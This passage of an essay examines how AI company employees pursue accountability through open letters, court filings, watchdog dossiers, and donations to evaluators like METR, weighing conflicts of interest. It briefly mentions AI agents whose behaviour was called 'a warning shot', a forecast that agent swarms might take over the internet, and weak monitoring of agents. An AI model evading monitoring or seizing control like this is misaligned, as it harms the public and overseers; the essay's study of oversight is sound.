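*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers in a copy of the list from the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which disclosed no confidential information. In 2024 he had objected that the Right to Warn letter would let staff disclose such information.

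Signing the letter was unusually safe. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Still, 267 people, almost a quarter of the first day's signers, kept their names off the public list. They may have had reasons other than fear of their employers, such as avoiding online abuse, but the number suggests that many staff feel exposed even when they agree with their own chief executive.

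The public learned from the open letter how many insiders share a view. The letter contains no claims about what any particular company did. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a calculation by the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by LinkedIn headcounts to get 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the letter.

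Open letters also show signers which colleagues share their concerns. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees published a letter on military AI that accused officials of trying to divide the companies. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). An engineer who thinks she is the only worried person on her team will probably keep quiet. If she finds forty colleagues on a public list, she knows whom to talk to, and her employer would find it harder to single her out.

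The letter had to be worded vaguely to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that it was "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it, and nobody would begin by praising its potential for commuters. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but thought that the letter said about as much as anyone could get these people to sign. He is probably right, and the vague wording also allowed the companies to endorse the letter without giving anything up. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to pace AI, but did not promise to do anything differently that year.

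### Former employees in court

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees made a much more specific argument to people who could act on it. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission, and on 11 April the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to let the twelve file a brief, although they weren't parties to the lawsuit. If she accepted it, the brief would join the court record and she could consider its arguments, but she would not have to answer them.

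One of the twelve, Todor Markov, also supplied a three-page declaration stating that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's exit agreements. He also called the company's charter, its published promise to put humanity's interests first, "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. A declaration in a US federal court is normally made under penalty of perjury, so Markov took a legal risk that people posting on X don't.

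Markov's declaration mixes evidence with inference. As an employee at the time, he could testify to what Altman told staff. Whether Altman was lying depends on what Altman knew, and the papers Altman had signed don't settle that. Markov's claim that the charter was a facade is his interpretation.

He had interests on both sides of the case. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to his allegations about Altman, but said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere".

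#### The letter to the attorneys general

Twelve days later, more than 30 people published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Nine were former OpenAI employees, including five of the twelve from the brief. The signatories asked the officials to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring, demand information about it and make sure the nonprofit kept control of the company.

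The signers chose officials with power over the plan. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, explains that OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of both California, where the office oversees charities' assets, and Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated. OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. The signers based their case on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its leaders' past statements, which anyone could read. The officials could therefore see that the plan might breach a charity's legal duties without trusting the signers or sharing their views about AI risk.

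In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the corporation's shares and the right to appoint its directors. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

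The signers got a version of what they most wanted, though they did not stop the restructuring. The value of the foundation's control depends on whether its directors ever use it against the company's commercial interests. The 2026 dispute over monitoring was an early test, and the tests continued.

### The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025, after OpenAI had dropped its first plan, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a long dossier called "The OpenAI Files". The first monitors AI companies, and the second campaigns against the power of large technology firms. Their announcement, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025), says the dossier draws on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. It covers the exit contracts, broken safety commitments,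 rushed product launches and board members' possible conflicts of interest.

Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that much of the evidence in the "OpenAI Files" had already appeared in the press, and that the compilers relied on legal complaints, social media posts, news reports and open letters. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

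The compilers' contribution was to arrange the material. A single broken promise can look like an accident, and a reader who saw one article in 2023 and another in 2025 might never connect them. An investigator can also use the dossier as an index to decide which documents to request. A dossier appeals to staff mainly because it requires nothing new from them. Former employees who had already spoken took no further risk, and those still bound by confidentiality agreements could point to published facts instead of disclosing what they knew.

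Readers can trace each claim to its source, which is more than a resignation post allows, but the sources may overlap. If two newspapers relied on the same anonymous former employee, a list of 200 sources would include her account twice. The compilers were also campaigning against the restructuring, so they had no reason to look for examples of OpenAI keeping its word. They called for OpenAI to keep the caps on investors' profits, but the final structure removed those caps.

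### Which changes staff caused

Companies and lawmakers did a lot after staff spoke out in 2026, but much of it was already under way or had a more obvious cause than the staff's statements.

| What changed | What staff had done | Other causes | How far staff speech explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed tools for pacing AI, July 2026 | Published *Pacing the Frontier* | Many executives already agreed | Directly, but the endorsement cost nothing |
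| OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a $25 million political donation | Openly criticised the group that would have received it | Growing political backlash against AI | Probably a good deal |
| OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and a California auditing bill | Pressed the company to stop resisting regulation | Some regulation looked inevitable | Partly, though OpenAI gives a different account |
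| OpenAI's nonprofit kept control, 2025 | Filed the brief and signed the letter | The attorneys general, Musk's lawsuit, a coalition of California nonprofits | At most as a contribution |
| Chief executives called for a slowdown, September 2026 | Coxon resigned four days earlier | The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents | Perhaps the timing |
| Senate leaders worked on an AI bill | Coxon resigned | The work had begun by July | Not at all, for the decision to start |

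The September slowdown call is the easiest to misread, because it came four days after the most widely read resignation in the industry's history and looked like a reply to it. On 12 September Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Musk quickly agreed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives one of Amodei's reasons, that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months.

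But Altman had been moving that way since July. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He and other OpenAI leaders warned again days before Coxon's post. State lawmakers had also reacted to the incidents independently of Coxon. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Coxon may have made it easier for Amodei to speak that week, but the agents' behaviour was the main reason people had been persuaded.

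In July, weeks before Coxon's post, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, told Reuters about a bill on catastrophic risks, which he described as a long-running project. After the post, Senator Ted Cruz said that he was working on the bill with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Menin's reward bill was already before the New York Council when Coxon testified.

Staff have a better claim to have changed OpenAI's politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that employees say they helped move the company from fighting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives its positions. Both sides have a motive for their accounts, since employees like to feel influential and a company doesn't want to appear to be run by its researchers. A source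 close to the Trump administration, who disliked the result, also thought the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which slightly supports the employees' account because the source had no wish to flatter them.

If the employees are right, they had influence more because they are hard to replace than because of what they revealed. Curi describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep them. A contractor who reviews security logs may know more about a particular danger, but OpenAI can replace him within a month. Being hard to replace gives researchers only limited protection, as the three dismissals in October showed, and that protection will weaken if AI takes over more of their work.

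The clearest case of staff changing a company by speaking out is still OpenAI's reversal of its exit contracts in 2024, 12 days after Kokotajlo confirmed that he had refused to sign. Reporters had documents to publish, and Altman had to explain a specific clause in them. Coxon's post reached far more people, but Anthropic had no document to explain.

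## Donations from staff to outside watchdogs and evaluators

Staff who have no information to publish, or don't want to publish what they have, can fund outside groups that examine AI companies. Anthropic's employees will soon have a lot to give, since by one estimate they have pledged about $23 billion of stock to charity. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to an August 2026 figure in AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. If 1% of the pledged stock went to evaluators and watchdogs, they would get about $230 million. But the donors own part of a company that these groups are supposed to judge.

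### From shares to donations

In February 2026, just after a funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the company opened a tender offer in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March that buyers were struggling to find sellers, apparently because many employees thought the company was worth more.

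On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for a stock exchange listing that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). Many can't sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027, so most of the money they could donate hasn't reached any charity yet.

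An employee can sell shares and give a charity the cash, or give the shares themselves. In the United States, she usually pays no tax on the rise in value of shares she gives away. She can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder recommends grants. The organisation that runs the fund becomes the shares' legal owner, and she can take her tax deduction straight away. She can recommend a grant to an evaluator next month or in ten years, because these funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year. She can usually ask the fund not to tell the evaluator her name.

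*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for every share pledged by newer employees. Based on the workforce of 5,300 reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the average participant has pledged nearly $9 million, though the amounts probably vary greatly.

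| Source of money | Estimated value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at about $95 a share | Most can't move before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion at about $95 a share | Depends on what employees give |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company owns the fund and has set no timetable |
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | The co-founders can withdraw them |

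Only the first row is mainly non-executive staff's money. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimates for the first two rows. All four amounts change with the share price, which fell from $97.17 on the first day of trading to $87.64 on the third.

Much of this money may go to causes unrelated to AI. Many Anthropic employees are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and the charities most popular within it include several that hand out bed nets and malaria medicine. Even a small share of the money would be a lot for watchdogs.

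### Why staff money could help

Evaluators need money mainly because they compete with AI companies for the same people. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in a fundraising appeal that growing the team was the main constraint on METR's work, and that fast-rising pay at AI companies made recruiting harder. At the median Anthropic engineer's pay, $1 million a year would cover fewer than two engineers.

Staff also know which problems outsiders are neglecting. An engineer who has watched her company monitor its AI agents badly can fund the development of better tests of monitoring. This uses her inside knowledge without disclosing it, as long as she doesn't cite confidential details to explain her choice. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic staff spending money to improve their own industry,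 because they know it better than anyone.

Many separate donors would also help a field that depends heavily on one. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of charitable funding for AI safety and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Its main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, though they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. A thousand engineers could fund work that Coefficient Giving has overlooked or turned down, as long as they don't all rely on it for advice.

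The last advantage is that staff donations don't come out of the company's budget, so a manager who dislikes an evaluator can't cancel them. This is less true once the company matches them. On TechCrunch's figures, Anthropic would add about $2.30 for every dollar its employees give, so roughly 70% of the combined money would come from the company. An evaluator that accepts a matched gift is therefore taking company money, even if it refuses direct funding from the company. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the cost of the programme to investors.

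The match is in Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these carry no vote but otherwise have almost the same rights as ordinary shares. A nonprofit that kept them would therefore gain or lose money as Anthropic's share price changed.

### What a critical report costs a donor

Suppose a donor with $5 million of equity in her employer gives $100,000 to an evaluator. If the evaluator then reports that the company monitors its agents badly, and the company's value falls by 1%, she loses $50,000, half the amount she gave.

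If an employee held $10 million of her company's shares, and a favourable report would raise their value by 1% compared with a critical one, the favourable report would be worth $100,000 to her. Even if donating $100,000 to the evaluator made that report ten percentage points more likely, her expected gain would be only $10,000, a tenth of what she gave. Staff bribing evaluators with their own savings is therefore probably the wrong thing to worry about.

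The choice between recipients is a more realistic problem. Once she has decided to give $100,000, choosing a gentle evaluator over a harsh one costs her nothing extra, and the $10,000 gives her a reason to do it. She may not be aware of that reason and may simply find the gentle evaluator more sensible, as her colleagues do.

Planning to give the equity away doesn't solve this. The table shows who bears the loss from the same 1% fall, assuming her charities haven't yet sold any shares.

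| What she does with her $5 million of equity | Her own loss | Her charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of it | $50,000 | None |
| Pledges 80% to charity | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Pledges 80%, and the company gives three shares for each of hers | $10,000 | $160,000 |
| Sells everything before the report | None | None |

In the third row, someone who cares a lot about malaria has more reason to worry about the share price than someone who wants a bigger house. In a comment under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee defended keeping equity. They didn't think it affected their decisions much, and thought the good it could do was worth the risk. They had also considered irrevocably committing all of it to charity, which would have shown colleagues that they weren't working there for the money. But if they had committed $5 million and the company had given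 three shares for each of theirs, a 1% fall in the share price would still have cost their charities $200,000.

The sums are much larger for executives. If 80% of the co-founders' equity is worth $112 billion, each co-founder owns about $20 billion on average and would lose about $200 million if the equity's value fell by 1%.

### Karnofsky's remark and the groups that may go without

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to recommend that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. Those bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, then pointed out on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become external reviewers.

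Karnofsky deserves credit for saying this openly, because it is awkward for the policy. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares still has an interest in the share price if it hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff. Suppose it expects $2 million from people whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic stock. If its report lowers the share price by 5%, those people have less to give and may be less willing to give it to the reviewer. Karnofsky himself has close ties to both sides. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

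Critics expect staff money to favour groups that make Anthropic look responsible. Transformer predicted that evaluators, alignment researchers and groups designing practical rules would be well funded, and that PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would get little. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". PauseAI campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Its US director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

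A lack of donations to PauseAI wouldn't prove that staff were acting out of self-interest. People who believe in pausing AI are less likely to take a job at Anthropic, and those who do work there may honestly think PauseAI's campaign is a mistake. Whatever the reason, if staff money doubles the budgets of groups that accept Anthropic's general approach and adds nothing to those of its harshest critics, the critics will have a smaller share of the field's researchers, conferences and press coverage. Transformer also expected industry-friendly groups that oppose regulation to miss out, so staff money may go mostly to groups in the middle of the debate.

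Staff of one company could also fund scrutiny of another. An Anthropic engineer who funds a watchdog that mostly criticizes OpenAI would gain from a harsh report, and OpenAI could dismiss the watchdog as serving a competitor. This is a good reason for rules about staff donations to cover staff at every frontier AI company, not only the one under review.

Recipients may lose credibility even if no donor influences their work. The same forum commenter warned that opponents could present them as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar charge about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. He argues that many members are tied to the industry through billionaires, their charities and people who move between the two. These ties don't show that anyone has softened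 a finding, but readers can't check most of an evaluator's work, so they have to decide whether to trust it partly by looking at who pays for it.

### What recipients accept

METR's rules have become much stricter in about a year. In the appeal mentioned above, apparently from 2025, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She called this an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

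By March 2026, METR had told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it had usually been stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". METR now refuses any donation "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. It therefore made the full ban public sometime between mid-March and early December 2026.

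METR doesn't seem to have announced the change or explained it in detail. METR's *Why donate?* says only that relying on many independent donors keeps its evaluations "independent and trustworthy". The timing suggests other reasons. METR's work for AI companies became much more prominent in 2026, with its investigation at OpenAI and its new role inside Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff were about to become far richer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR had raised $71 million elsewhere, so it could afford to turn down the donations.

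The phrase "at the direction of" is well chosen because it covers donor-advised funds. Without it, an employee could recommend a grant from such a fund, and METR could truthfully say that the fund had made the donation. Former employees appear free to give, even if they still own equity. METR's published list of supporters includes David Farhi, and WIRED reports that an OpenAI research manager of that name left the company in 2025. The list doesn't show whether he still has a stake in OpenAI.

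| Organisation | Donations from AI companies | Donations from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money but accepts free use of models | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses money from frontier AI developers | Refuses for now |
| Epoch AI | Accepts | No specific rule known; lists donations of $70,000 or more |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | Not known | No published policy as of March 2026 |

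The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer, so a newsroom and an evaluator have nearly the same rule. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and less often judges one company's safety. Its largest listed donation is $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. It is unclear how AIWI and the Midas Project treat staff donations. AIWI says it has no ties to AI companies, but it might not count an individual employee's donation as a tie, and a whistleblower support group may well want AI company staff as donors.

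Banning donations from AI company staff would not remove their social ties to evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside. METR could apply that standard to individual projects, by keeping people with close ties to a company off any team that reviews it. Applying it to the whole organisation would be much harder, because people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked with the people who build them.

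### Testing the remedies

Groups that don't want to refuse all staff money can limit the damage in several ways. The donor with $5 million of equity is a useful test case for each.

METR's old cap of half its funding was far too high. Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $10 million accepts $100,000 a year from each of 49 Anthropic employees. No single donor matters much, but a report that lowers Anthropic's share price costs all 49 of them money at once. If half then stop giving, the evaluator loses about a quarter of its budget. A cap doesn't change what donors want, but it limits how much the evaluator can lose if they get angry. With a cap of 5% on all donations from one company's staff, the most it could lose is $500,000, which it could probably survive without dismissing anyone.

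**Excluding executives** keeps out the people with the most equity and those who decide whether an evaluator gets access. It is worth doing and easy to enforce, but it wouldn't affect the donor in the example if she is an engineer. The rule should also exclude any employee who supplies the evaluator with evidence or negotiates with it, as METR's March rule partly did, since these employees may be fairly junior.

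With a pooled fund, the donor gives to the fund and an independent grantmaker decides who gets the money. If an employee puts $100,000 into a pool of $50 million, she can't use it to reward a gentle evaluator or punish a harsh one. The fund could also support critics whom few employees would choose to fund. Anthropic seems to agree with the principle. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when the company announced it was paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better.

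But a grantmaker who wants donations next year has to keep donors happy too. If Anthropic staff supply 80% of the pool, they have much the same influence as if they gave directly. So the fund needs its own limit on money from any one company's staff, and grantmakers who don't have close ties to that company. Open Philanthropy required the people who investigated its grants to list relevant relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. That is a good model, as long as someone else makes the decision when there is a conflict.

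METR may already receive money from AI company staff through pooled funds. It accepts donations from such funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and Transformer expected Longview to be among the beneficiaries of Anthropic employees' giving. A grant that Longview chooses isn't "at the direction of" an employee, so it would seem to comply with METR's rule. This is a reasonable compromise if METR asks each fund how much of its money comes from AI company staff and publishes the answer.

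**Disclosure.** Epoch AI's list would include the donor's $100,000 but not a gift of $60,000, and naming donors doesn't reveal what they own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) similarly criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations because it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also objects that the standard's check on evaluators' employment misses pending job offers. A job offer could influence an evaluator more than a donation does, since the money would go to the evaluator personally.

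Publishing donors' names could discourage the most useful donors, because an employee who funds her employer's harshest critic may not want her manager to know. Recipients could instead publish the total they get from each company's staff and let an outside accountant check the names. Readers mostly need to know whether Anthropic's staff, for example, supply 2% or 40% of the budget.

If a donor pays a multi-year gift in full at the start, she can't withhold money after a critical report. If she instead promises $20,000 a year for five years and stops after such a report in the second year, the evaluator loses $60,000. The evaluator should insist on cash, or sell any shares as soon as it can, because a report that lowers Anthropic's share price also lowers the value of a gift of Anthropic stock. An evaluator paid in advance may still hope for another gift in the sixth year, but that is a long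 way off given how fast AI changes.

None of these works well alone. The strongest combination is probably a pooled fund that takes money from several companies' staff and from outsiders, and makes multi-year cash grants. It would suit watchdogs, legal funds and critics who get no special access to companies and can't easily raise money elsewhere. An evaluator that works inside a company and tells the public whether that company is safe should follow METR and refuse direct donations from staff, because much of its value depends on people believing it. Small evaluators will find it harder to refuse than METR did, and a pooled fund would help them most.

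### Political donations

Staff can also donate to political candidates who want stricter AI laws. These donations raise fewer problems than donations to evaluators, because politicians don't claim to be impartial and voters expect their backers to have opinions.

In the best-known case, WIRED reported in July 2026 that a group of OpenAI employees had donated to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.) Guardrails Alliance supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, and sees itself as a counterweight to Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had spent four years working to reduce AI's harms to society, told WIRED he feared the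 research would "have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 in total. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that two workers had given $205,000. Nearly all the money therefore seems to have come from two people. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to Leading the Future and a pro-Trump super PAC, more than 230 times as much as the seven employees.

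Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $300,000 supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent $6 million against him, and he lost the primary in June. The employees' donations are still decent evidence that some staff will fund causes their own leaders oppose. This counts a little against the prediction that staff never act against the companies that pay them.

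Direct donations to campaigns may go further than donations to super PACs. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of Bores and three other politicians, according to Transformer. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that a campaign can spend this money on whatever it needs most, such as staff or rallies. A super PAC spends some of its money on its own salaries and can use the rest only for advertising and advocacy that it plans without the campaign. Federal law limits how much one person can give directly to a candidate, so a hundred engineers can together give a candidate more than one very rich executive can.

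Companies can also organise their staff's giving. In April 2026 Anthropic created AnthroPAC, which collects money from employees and can give up to $5,000 per candidate. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* predicted that it would support candidates who fit Anthropic's interests in AI policy. Although employees fund it, AnthroPAC is closer to lobbying by the company than to the donations OpenAI's employees made. OpenAI has no such committee, and its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that employees are free to donate in a personal capacity.

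These donations are much easier to trace than a grant from a donor-advised fund, because federal committees have to name their larger donors and the donors' employers. That helps voters, but it also lets Brockman look up which of his employees donated to oppose him. California's Labor Code forbids employers from controlling their staff's political activities or influencing them with threats of dismissal. An employee who lost her job after such a donation would still have to show that politics was the reason.
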